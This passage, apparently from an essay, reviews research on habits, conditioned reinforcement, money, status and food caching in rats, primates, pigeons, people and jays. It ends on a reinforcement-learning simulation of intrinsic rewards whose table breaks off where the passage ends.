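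The test has to run without food. If each press brought a pellet the rat now found sickening, the pellets would punish pressing, and even a pure habit would fade. Without food, the rat can only combine two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are nasty. Researchers often run a second test with food afterwards to check that the rats had come to dislike it.

The first attempts failed to show any effect of devaluation. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a successful experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Rats earned either sugar or grain pellets by pressing a lever and received the other kind free. Adams and Dickinson then paired one kind with nausea until the rats refused to eat it. Rats made averse to the earned pellets pressed less than rats made averse to the free ones. Both groups had been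 ill and had lost a food they liked, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

A rat pressing a lever for pellets is not seeking power, since pellets only satisfy hunger. But researchers control the rat's whole history with the lever, which makes it much easier to tell whether it presses out of habit or as part of a plan.

### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams (1982) tested whether practice would make rats indifferent to the result. One group earned 100 pellets and another 500, at one pellet per press. After devaluation, the 100-pellet rats pressed significantly less than rats with similar training that still liked the food. The 500-pellet rats pressed about as much whether or not they still liked it. When Adams brought the food back, rats that disliked it pressed less regardless of how much they had trained. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the pellets but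 had kept pressing in the earlier test anyway.

Further experiments varied the training, and Nelson reports these results:

| Training | Did rats press less once they disliked the food? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets for 100 presses | yes |
| 500 pellets for 500 presses | no |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 2 days | yes |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 10 days | no |
| about 100 pellets earned, many more received free | no |

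Repetition alone does not explain this pattern. Rats that made 500 presses in two days still pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that spread the same number over ten days did not. The rats in the last row earned no more pellets than the lightly trained rats but ate as many as the heavily trained ones, and that was enough to make their pressing insensitive to devaluation.

The reward schedule matters too. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) gave rats two sessions of 30 pellets on one schedule or the other. They matched some groups for the chance that a press would produce food and others for the time between pellets. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained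 ones.

Perez and Dickinson trace this to how closely pressing and food vary together. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, the schedules are roughly

ratio: Y = nB

interval: Y = B / (tB + a)

where n is the chance that a press pays, t is the average time before food becomes available, and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose n is 0.1, t is one minute and a is 1. A rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its food on the ratio schedule, from 1 pellet a minute to 2. On the interval schedule its food rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, so the rat gets very little evidence that pressing harder does anything.

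A similar idea may explain why practice produces habits. In Nelson's own experiments, habits developed as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and a rat that always presses at the same rate can't observe how much food a different rate would produce. When Nelson changed the schedule or the size of the reward after long training, the rats again appeared sensitive to the food's value.

Habits can also persist when they have a downside for the animal. Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets, then introduced a sugar solution that arrived without any pressing but was delayed if the rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both. Pressing still earned pellets, but these rats failed to take account of the new delay.

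### How reliable the effect is in rats

Overtraining does not always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on more than one response and more than one reward, and found that a heavily practised response was as sensitive to devaluation as a moderately practised one. In a 1988 study, they found that the heavily practised response was more sensitive. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats trained with a choice of two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule, stayed sensitive to devaluation even when only one lever was present at the test. Rats given the same amount of training with one lever did not.

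Behaviour can also remain sensitive to devaluation after very long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule. Letting them drink alcohol beforehand reduced their pressing both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive over time and others less.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats on an interval schedule ignored devaluation after two and eight sessions but adjusted to it after 16. This early insensitivity is hard to explain on the usual account, in which animals pursue a goal at first and act from habit later. The original finding is well supported when a single response earns a single reward on a suitable schedule, but it doesn't hold for all practice.

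### Two systems in the rat's brain

Damage to some brain regions can remove one kind of control and leave the other, which suggests that habit is more than a weak form of planning. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged one of two neighbouring regions deep in the brains of rats, then trained them long enough for a normal rat to form a habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learned to press the lever but pressed less after devaluation, which showed that they had not formed a habit. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum ignored devaluation, as did rats that had surgery without brain damage.

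Killcross and Coutureau (2003) found a similar split at the front of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored devaluation even after brief training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex remained sensitive to it even after long training.

In a second study the same year, Coutureau and Killcross let rats form a habit first and then temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex. The rats began to take the food's value into account again, so they had not forgotten what pressing led to. Something had been keeping that knowledge from affecting how they pressed.

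### Why long training favours stored values

If an animal has both systems, something must determine which one controls a given act. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that control goes to whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of the act's value.

One system plans by following the steps from pressing the lever to getting the food. The other stores a value for pressing, as the learner with the emptied box did, and that value doesn't change when the rat stops wanting the food.

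Planning makes better use of limited experience. When a rat learns something new about the food, it can use planning to apply that knowledge immediately to every action that leads to the food, whereas stored values update only step by step. But each step of planning adds some error, because following many branches is demanding and the rat has to approximate. Looking up a stored value adds almost no error. As experience accumulates, planning's early advantage matters less, while its calculation errors remain.

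Some invented numbers show how control can shift between planned and stored values. Suppose the uncertainty of a planned value is 100/n + 2k, where n is the number of pellets earned so far and k is the number of steps to work through. Suppose the uncertainty of a stored value is 400/n + 2, where the final 2 allows for the chance that the world has changed since the animal stored the value. Pressing the lever is two steps from eating (k = 2), and going to the food tray is one (k = 1).

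| Pellets earned | Act | Uncertainty of planned value | Uncertainty of stored value | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | pressing | 5 | 6 | planning |
| 100 | going to the tray | 3 | 6 | planning |
| 500 | pressing | 4.2 | 2.8 | stored value |
| 500 | going to the tray | 2.2 | 2.8 | planning |

After 150 pellets, stored value controls lever pressing, but it never controls visits to the food tray. Daw and colleagues' simulations produced the same pattern. They also explain why rats with two levers and two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. These rats spread their experience over more acts and situations, so they have less experience of each one, and planning keeps the advantage it has when data are scarce.

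The evidence about the tray is more limited than the evidence about the lever, as Daw and colleagues acknowledge. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* adds an experiment in which rats, after devaluation, pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked the food, but went to the tray less. A single animal can therefore act from habit at one step of a sequence and take account of the result at the next.

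Daw and colleagues designed the model around findings that were already known, so reproducing them supports it only moderately. The rats that ignored devaluation after two sessions are a problem for it, because the model predicts that planning is in control when experience is scarcest. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a rival model that reproduces the effect of overtraining by weighing the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. In another rival model, by Perez and Dickinson, the two systems' influences add together instead of competing.

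Devaluation also doesn't show exactly what a habitual rat has stored. The rat would keep pressing whether it had stored a number for how much pressing is worth or only Thorndike's link between lever and press.

### The trouble with people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to find the same effect in people. Participants trained for one day or three to press keys for two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

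Later attempts to reproduce this failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits in the laboratory, two of them with a task very similar to Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues then ran the experiment at several sites and found that devaluation reduced pressing by similar amounts after short and long training. *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (Gera, Bar Or and colleagues, 2023), which Tricomi co-authored, repeated the experiment in a brain scanner, as in the original, and found almost the same result as Pool's group.

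Pool's and Gera's teams both noticed that most participants had hardly adjusted their pressing. They suggested that the task creates habits so effectively that one day is enough, so further training would have no additional effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack because they could save it for later.

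To test this, they trained 107 students for one or three days to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. Then they announced that one of the two would now cost money. Most students sharply reduced their pressing for it, and more did so after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). If a habit had already reached full strength after one day, two more days of practice should not have weakened it.

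Students who rated the costly picture as less unpleasant also adjusted their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32 between how well devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed. The equivalent correlations in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are too weak to explain all of the persistent pressing. Telling people that a picture now costs money also encourages them to think before they press, so the experiment is poorly suited to detecting habits that thinking can suppress. But it undermines the claim that people who kept pressing for snacks must have been acting from habit.

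Making a response prevent the reward doesn't reveal habits in people either, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic to the people making them, but didn't make the responses less sensitive to the value of the result.

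People do show the effect of practice when they have to hurry. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019), participants practised the correct responses to four cues for several days, and then the researchers changed the correct response for two of them. The participants learned the new rule, but when the researchers gave them only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare after a cue appeared, they tended to make the old response. With more time, they made the new one.

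*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* compared people with more and less practice at switching between two sets of responses. Heavily trained people favoured the practised set more when they answered within about half a second to a second, and the difference had mostly disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. Both experiments are good evidence that practice leaves a response prepared and that people override it if they have time. But they changed which response was correct, not whether people wanted the reward, so they don't show people working for a reward that has lost its value.

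### What weakens a habit

The rats in Adams's experiments kept pressing for food they disliked only until the presses delivered that food again, and then they pressed less. A habit therefore persists despite a bad result only while the animal doesn't experience that result, though there are exceptions. In the amphetamine study, rats that had also received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing even when the presses delivered the food that had made them ill.

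Habits also depend on surroundings. Nelson repeats an example from a diary study by James Reason (1979), in which a man on his way to get his car out passed through the back porch and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket. He didn't want to garden, but he usually dressed for it on the porch. If he had taken a different route to the garage, he would presumably have gone straight to the car.

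*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* gives this dependence as one reason laboratories struggle to produce habits in people, since a testing room is unlike the places where they live. The paper also notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, whereas experiments usually fit the training into a short period. Adams's rats needed their presses spread over ten days, which supports that explanation. But people may simply be better than rats at stopping themselves.

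Wood and colleagues reanalysed records of people's action slips and found that habitual responses start regardless of the person's goal, but can also help with that goal. For the man in the porch, his habit would have helped on any day when he meant to garden.

A habit of pressing a lever doesn't help a rat once the lever is gone, but a learned value can still lead it to new actions. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen even after the goal has lost its value. Animals will learn a new response to produce a signal that used to come with food, even when they no longer want the food, because the signal has kept a value of its own.

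## Tokens, money and status

In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral object or signal that has often accompanied a reward comes to act as a reward itself. Animals show this when they work for a signal of food they no longer want. Money is the obvious human example, since people learn to value it although it meets no bodily need itself.

An animal that works for a signal may do so because it expects food to follow, so its effort doesn't prove that the signal has become an end. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this with rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. Rigoli (2025) describes the procedure in *On the origin of the reward function*. The rats first saw a visual cue before each delivery of sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever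 that produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it anyway.

A standard model of how a cue acquires its worth uses a simpler version of the rule from the tool-and-box example:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α [R(t) − V(t)]

where V is the stored value of the cue and R is the reward that follows it on trial t. With the learning rate α at 0.1 and a reward worth 10, 20 pairings bring the cue's value from 0 to 8.8. If the rat then falls ill on sugar water while the cue is absent, the cue's value stays at 8.8, because the rule changes V only when the cue appears. Showing the cue 20 times with no reward brings it down to 1.1. A conditioned reinforcer can therefore outlive the reward behind it, but only until the animal has had enough experience of getting the cue and nothing else.

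A cue's stored value may last longer the further the cue is from the original reward. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli reviews, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone's value no longer depended on the food. But these responses were automatic, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food is devalued.

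### Chimpanzees with poker chips

Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) recounts the best-known token experiments, which John Wolfe carried out at Yale and published in 1936. Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that returned one grape per chip. He also threw down brass slugs, which fitted the slot but returned no grapes. Within days the chimpanzees ignored the slugs, while three females who shared a cage scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another.

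The chimpanzees also lifted a weighted handle as readily for chips as for grapes. A chimpanzee named Velt stopped working if he had to hold his chips for an hour, but Moos and Bimba worked for chips that they couldn't spend until the next day. Moos once collected 185 in ten minutes, brushing each chip to the floor so he could lift the handle again.

Moos worked much less when he already had chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 before he started, he lifted the handle 13 times, and repeated tests gave much the same result. When he started with none, he almost always lifted it at least 100 times. He wasn't simply working toward a fixed total, since a chimpanzee who wanted 100 chips and already had 30 should have earned another 70. Instead, the value of chips to him fell quickly as his pile grew.

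The chimpanzees also treated chips as a means when they had several kinds. Wolfe repeatedly gave three of them a choice between chips for water and chips for peanuts, after 16 hours without one or the other. All three generally took the chips for whichever they had gone without. In another test, a chimpanzee named Bula was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She snatched up a yellow chip, which paid for a ride back to her home cage, and used it at once.

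Competition over chips could be fierce. Bula took nearly all the chips in a cage she shared with Bimba, pushed Bimba away from the vending machine, and handed her the peel of the oranges Bula had bought. Moos took chips from Velt until Velt stopped collecting them in his presence. *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees* reports similar rivalry within families, where the young sometimes took more tokens than their mothers and cried over the tokens. But a chip was worth a grape in these colonies, so the chimpanzees may have been competing for food.

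In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner recalls conditioning a rat to behave in a way similar to the trading chimpanzees. He wanted to show that ordinary reinforcement could explain the trading, which some writers had taken as a sign of symbolic thought.

The behaviour of a capuchin monkey called Trader is harder to interpret. He exchanged coloured chips for food with a psychologist, and sometimes handed over green chips, which bought bread he wouldn't eat, or yellow chips, which bought nothing. He usually did so just after eating a lot of his favourite food. Natural History's explanation is that he liked making a deal, but he might equally have been keeping his good chips for later. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports something similar in birds, which sometimes pushed other objects through the wire when they had no tokens.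 The paper suggests that the birds had linked the act of exchanging with food and had never attached a value to the tokens. An animal that trades worthless things may therefore be trading out of habit, without valuing the things themselves.

### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Unlike a grape token, money buys almost anything. In 1953 Skinner gave the name "generalized reinforcer" to something that an animal or person has learned to associate with several kinds of reward. He argued that it should be stronger than a token for a single reward because some relevant need is usually present. Suppose an animal is hungry 30 percent of the time and, independently, thirsty 20 percent of the time. A food token is useful 30 percent of the time, while a token for either food or water is useful 44 percent of the time. Each further need it can meet raises the figure, which makes a general token a small-scale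 version of power.

The argument is plausible, but it went largely untested in animals for decades. In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) let six pigeons peck for tokens, small lamps that lit up above the keys. Some tokens bought food, some water and some either. A pigeon could spend its tokens only during an exchange period, which it opened by pecking another key anywhere from once to 150 or more times.

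The pigeons saved more tokens before spending them when opening the exchange took more pecks. Saving reduces the number of pecks per drink. If opening the exchange takes 50 pecks and earning each token takes one, a pigeon that spends its tokens singly makes 51 pecks per drink, and one that saves up six makes about 9. Saving more tokens is therefore not evidence that a pigeon likes having them. However, the pigeons saved much less when the lamps stayed dark as they earned tokens, so that they couldn't see what they had.

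DeFulio and colleagues found some support for Skinner in thirsty pigeons that had free access to food outside the experiment. When a water token and a general token each took one peck to earn, the pigeons earned on average 3.65 general tokens for every water token. Usefulness alone is a poor explanation for this preference, because the pigeons spent nearly all the general tokens on water and so gained little from the option of buying food. But the ratio ranged from 10 to 1 in one bird to about 1 to 3 in another.

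Hungry pigeons also kept earning general tokens when each token required so many responses that they stopped earning food tokens entirely. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pigeons couldn't earn food tokens in half of each session, and general tokens were then their only way to get food.

Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, compared the same three kinds of token over a wider range of prices. The pigeons worked hardest for food tokens, then general tokens, then water tokens, and their choices followed the same order. Rigoli considers the support for Skinner's idea modest at best. He proposes instead that a token gains value by predicting reward in many contexts, such as several markets instead of one, but nobody has tested this systematically. The premise that learning favours whatever helps across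 many tasks therefore has less support from token experiments than the example of money suggests.

### Wages on the ward

In the 1960s Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin introduced a token system on a psychiatric ward in an Illinois hospital. Long-stay patients earned tokens by looking after themselves and by doing jobs such as serving meals or washing laundry. They could spend the tokens on a choice of bedroom, a walk outside the ward, time with staff, or sweets and cigarettes. When Ayllon and Azrin handed out tokens regardless of what patients did, work on the ward fell almost to nothing. It recovered when patients had to earn the tokens again.

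The patients had evidently not formed a habit of working that could last without pay, nor had they come to value the work for its own sake. Their response to free tokens resembles Moos's response to his 30 free chips. The experiment can't show whether they had come to value the tokens for their own sake, because they could still buy things with them throughout. Testing that would have required closing the ward's shop while continuing to pay the patients tokens for their work.

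Token economies later spread to schools. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on reinforcement learning and autism, meta-analyses find large effects in classrooms, although one evaluation found the underlying studies too weak to call the method a best practice. Only 18 of 96 published studies described every main component fully enough for others to repeat it. The missing details include when people could exchange tokens and for what, which makes it harder to learn why tokens work.

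### From means to part of the end

Long before these experiments, John Stuart Mill argued that people can come to want money for itself. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he defended the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end against the objection that some people desire virtue for its own sake. Mill replied that virtue can become part of happiness, as money can. Money is originally worth only what it will buy, but many people want to possess it more than they want to use it, and their desire for it can grow while their desires for the things it buys fade. For these people, Mill argued, money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it.

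Mill thought the same was true of power and fame, except that both seem to bring some immediate pleasure of their own, which money doesn't. He still traced their strongest attraction to the help they give in getting everything else we want, and thought people come to desire them so intensely because of this constant association.

Gordon Allport argued more broadly in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but don't go on depending on them. In his examples, a former sailor longs for the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living. A craftsman works carefully even when his income no longer depends on it. A miser who learned thrift in poverty becomes more miserly after he has grown rich.

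Allport's phrase describes such cases well but is little help in predicting them. Most of what people do for a living doesn't become a passion, and he needed to explain why some means become independent of their original ends and others don't. Conditioned reinforcement offers part of an explanation, because it predicts that a means will lose its learned value when it repeatedly leads to nothing. Money rarely leads to nothing, since even a miser sometimes buys bread, and each purchase renews the link between money and reward. The miser's love of money can therefore persist without being autonomous in Allport's sense. The sailor is a better example for Allport, if the sea really has stopped bringing him anything else he wants.

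Rigoli suggests that storing worth this way saves a limited brain a great deal of computation. An agent gains the same advantage when it seeks money without checking each time whether money would help.

Stephen Lea and Paul Webley set out a different possibility in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006). On the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. On the drug theory, money also acts directly on the human instincts for trading and for playing with objects, much as a drug produces the effect of a natural reward without its biological benefit. Lea and Webley argued that the tool theory doesn't explain some facts, such as people's reluctance to give money as a present even though the recipient could spend it on anything.

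A defender of the tool theory can fairly reply in that case that choosing a present shows effort that giving a banknote doesn't. The drug theory competes with Mill's account as much as with the tool theory. If money appeals to an instinct for trading, people may want it for itself without having learned to want it through what it bought them.

### Prudence or accumulation

Much of what looks like love of money may be careful planning. A woman of 70 who spends $30,000 a year needs $300,000 if she lives to 80 and $900,000 if she lives to 100. If she prepares for the longer life and dies at 80, she leaves $600,000 unspent, and her neighbours may think her a miser. She may also want to leave something to her children. Even the growing desire for money that Mill noticed in people with fading appetites could be prudence, since illness is expensive and the old can't easily go back to work.

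Long working hours are equally ambiguous. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) notes that American output per hour rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year shrank only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. People might be accumulating money for its own sake, or they might want larger houses, better medicine and a safer old age.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues tried to remove such reasons in the laboratory. In their first experiment, people listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. One group earned a chocolate for every 20 presses, and the other for every 120. Afterwards the participants could eat their chocolates, but they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home.

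| | Presses per chocolate | Chocolates earned | Presses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 20 | 10.7 | about 214 |
| Low earners | 120 | 2.5 | about 300 |

High earners ate only 4.3 chocolates on average, so they had listened to the noise about 128 times for chocolates they left behind. They earned chocolates at six times the low earners' rate but still did more than two thirds as much work. Hsee's explanation is that people kept pressing until they were tired and didn't consider how many chocolates they wanted.

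People unsure how hungry they will be might sensibly earn one or two extra, but that uncertainty doesn't easily explain earning more than double what they eat. Boredom is a stronger alternative explanation, because pressing a button gave people something to do. The second experiment gave excess earnings a downside. Participants earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes, so each additional joke left less time for the others. On average, the best number was 6.6 jokes, which allows about 27 seconds each, but participants earned 11.3, which allows about 16.

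Other participants first had to think about how many jokes they wanted. They earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier at the end. Boredom would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

Prudent saving can't explain these results, because the participants couldn't use the surplus later. The results don't support Mill either, because a person who valued having more jokes for its own sake would still want them after being asked for a number. A brief question stopped the excess, which suggests that people were following a rule such as "earn while you can" without checking whether it applied. The rule usually works well outside the laboratory, because people can keep what they don't use. Hsee doesn't claim that the findings carry over directly to real life, where people have far longer to think about how much they need.

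Prudence also fits most of the animal evidence, including the pigeons that saved when spending tokens took more work and Moos, who worked less when he already had many tokens. It doesn't explain why Parkinson's rats worked for a cue after the sugar water it had been paired with had become repellent, and it doesn't easily explain why the thirsty pigeons preferred general tokens. The best evidence that a means can become an end therefore comes from animals. In people, the best evidence of needless accumulation suggests that they were following a rule without examining it.

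### Wanting to be admired

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. It often brings money, allies and influence, so a planner would seek it whatever her other goals were. Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland argued in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015) that people also want it for its own sake. They reviewed the research and concluded that people of many cultures and ages pursue status, that lacking it harms their well-being, and that other motives can't fully explain why they pursue it.

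Some evidence separates status from material success. Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that people's happiness was more closely related to the respect they had within their own groups, such as friends or fellow students, than to their income and education. In an experiment published in 2004, Bernardo Huberman and colleagues had players compete in a contest where spending more raised their chance of winning but lowered their expected earnings. Players spent more when the winner received public recognition, although the recognition itself had no effect on their earnings.

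Another explanation is that people value status for what it usually brings. Respected people may be happier because of the help and company they receive. Public recognition could be useful after the contest if the players knew one another or expected to meet again. A player might also have learned over years that admiration leads to good things, and responded to applause without considering whether it would do so this time. Status would then be a learned value, like money. The contest shows that people will pay for recognition that earns them nothing in the game, but it can't show whether they learned to value recognition or were born valuing it.

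People may also come to want something because others want it, even if they have never benefited from it themselves. In a study that Rigoli describes, children aged three to five received plastic discs for correct answers, and the discs didn't improve their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, even on a different task. Rigoli takes this as the best available evidence that people adopt the ends they see others pursue. The children may instead have wanted the discs because they marked other children out for approval, which would make the discs a small form of status. Either way, the children had never exchanged the discs for anything, so a widespread desire for money or rank need not come from each person's own experience of its uses.

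## Food storing and the urge to accumulate

A bird that hatches in spring and hides food that autumn has never lived through a winter, so it can't have learned from experience what the food is for. Natural selection can explain the behaviour. If birds with an urge to hide food survived more winters than others, their descendants would inherit that urge without having to work out why storing food helps.

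### An urge that experience can redirect

Many animals hide food when it is plentiful and recover it when it is scarce. A Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, may hide food in October and come back for it up to nine months later. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, argue that the motive to store food is innate, at least in scrub-jays. Their hand-raised birds stored food without training, and hid inedible things such as stones when they had no suitable food.

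Captive jays have no winter shortage to prepare for, but they still store a lot. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, gave eight jays 20 peanuts each, and the birds hid about 14 on average. But jays store less overall when they have just eaten their fill of one food, and they store especially little of that food.

Experience also affects storing. Clayton and colleagues let jays hide peanuts and wax moth larvae, their favourite food, and returned the storage trays four hours or four days later. The peanuts were always intact, but one group found its larvae gone and another found them soaked in detergent and bitter quinine. After two trials, the birds with spoiled larvae were storing fewer larvae than peanuts, and by the fourth they were storing almost none. They still ate fresh larvae in preference to peanuts,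 so they hadn't lost their taste for them. The birds whose larvae disappeared learned more slowly, perhaps because an empty hiding place could also mean that they had forgotten where the food was.

Both groups stored more peanuts instead. Experience had changed what they stored, but they went on storing. Rats seem to be less flexible. Clayton and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenzie, Bird and Roberts (2005) in which rats kept storing food in places where it was always spoiled or stolen, even though they could discover the loss within 45 minutes.

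Jays look ahead when they search for what they have hidden. In another experiment, they hid three peanuts and three dog biscuits in each of two trays. They then recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the biscuits from the second, and ate biscuits until they were tired of them. They had handled peanuts six times at the first tray and three times at the second, so a bird guided by simple association should have searched the first. The jays mostly searched the second tray, on the side where the peanuts should still have been. This experiment applies the outcome devaluation test to searching, and doesn't show whether the birds were thinking of the later meal when they hid the food.

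### Storing for tomorrow's breakfast

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act on a need they don't feel at the time. Two experiments on western scrub-jays challenged this in 2007. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes both experiments and the rival explanations.

In the first study, Raby and colleagues let jays spend six mornings, each in one of two compartments. One compartment always had breakfast, while the other had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. On the sixth evening they received whole food and could hide it in either compartment. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. When each compartment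 offered a different food in the morning, the jays preferred to stock each one with the food it lacked.

Correia and colleagues arranged for jays to be full of a food when they stored it but to want it when they recovered it. They reported that the birds favoured the food they would want later. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis argued that the jays had not preferred that food.

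Amodio and colleagues discuss two explanations that don't require foresight. A jay that recovers food it wants may remember having hidden it and so become more likely to hide that kind of food again. This could explain Correia's result, because those birds stored and recovered food several times, but not Raby's, because those birds had only one chance to store. Raby's birds may instead have followed a compensatory rule of putting food where there had been little of it. Such a rule would spread a bird's supplies so that a thief couldn't take them all.

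To separate planning from compensation, Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays with three compartments. The birds visited one compartment each morning in a three-day cycle, while food was available every second day. For birds that found food on the first morning, the schedule was:

| Compartment | Days with food | Days without food | What the next visit should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 7 | 4 | no food on day 10 |
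| B | 5 | 2 and 8 | food on day 11 |
| C | 3 and 9 | 6 | no food on day 12 |

A compensating bird should store most in B, where food had been scarcest. A planning bird should store in A, or in both A and C, since those compartments would be empty on its next visit.

The six birds did neither consistently. One hid 7, 8 and 7 items in the three compartments, and two others also spread their food almost evenly. When Amodio and colleagues compared statistical models, an even spread had a probability of 0.72, compensation 0.16 and planning 0.002. An earlier version of the experiment with two kinds of food supported neither compensation nor planning.

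This is weak evidence against planning in scrub-jays. The test used another species, each visit lasted 15 minutes instead of the two hours Raby's birds had, and the birds had to track two overlapping cycles. Each bird also took the final test only once. But other results have not strengthened the case for foresight. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not store food for a breakfast they would otherwise miss. Raby's finding is striking, but it comes from eight birds, and a simple rule would also produce it.

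### Stress as an explanation

Scrub-jays also move food that another bird watched them hide. They may be protecting it from theft, but van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, proposed that stress makes them want to store more. The researchers started from evidence that birds store more when their habitat is poor or their body weight is low.

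They built a simulated bird that stored more food under stress and sometimes forgot where its food was. In the first session, being watched by another bird caused it stress, so it moved its food around. Later, it searched many places it remembered using that were now empty. Finding no food there caused more stress, so it moved still more food. The simulation reproduced the jays' behaviour even though the simulated bird didn't remember being watched.

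Thom and Clayton tested the assumption that stress leads to more storing. They removed all the peanuts their eight jays had hidden, then gave the birds 40 more. The jays stored no more after searching the emptied tray than after searching one where they had never had anything to store. But they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the emptied tray, so they had apparently noticed the loss.

In a second experiment, the same jays hid some peanuts while another bird watched and others in private, all in one tray. They later moved more of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. Stress from failed searches should have led them to move both equally, so this result is hard to explain with the simulation. But Thom and Clayton didn't measure stress, and the theft may not have caused much. Their results are evidence against stress as the reason jays move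 food they were seen hiding, but don't show whether hunger or a harsh habitat makes birds store more.

### Why selection would favour a taste for a means

Samuelson and Swinkels argued that valuing intermediate steps, such as eating, helps an animal that doesn't fully understand how the world works. In their view, only an agent with that understanding would do best by wanting just to leave descendants and working out the rest for itself.

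The value of storing food is especially hard to learn. Suppose a bird values food 1 percent less for each day it has to wait. A seed it will eat in 270 days is then worth only about 7 percent as much as one it can eat now. The bird would also have to survive a winter before it could learn that storing has even this small value. A bird that inherits a liking for hiding seeds can start storing in its first autumn.

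In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues used simulations to show how such a liking could benefit an agent. They defined fitness as the number of meals an agent ate in its lifetime and reward as whatever the agent tried to obtain. They then searched for the rewards that led to the highest fitness.

In one environment, an agent lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two corners. The boxes didn't move during an agent's life, but their corners varied between agents. A closed box always contained food. After opening it, the agent had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. The agent learned by the same rule as the learner with the tool and the box.

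Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 sets of rewards. The table compares the best set overall with the best of those that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry.

| Agent's situation | Best rewards overall | Best rewards based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
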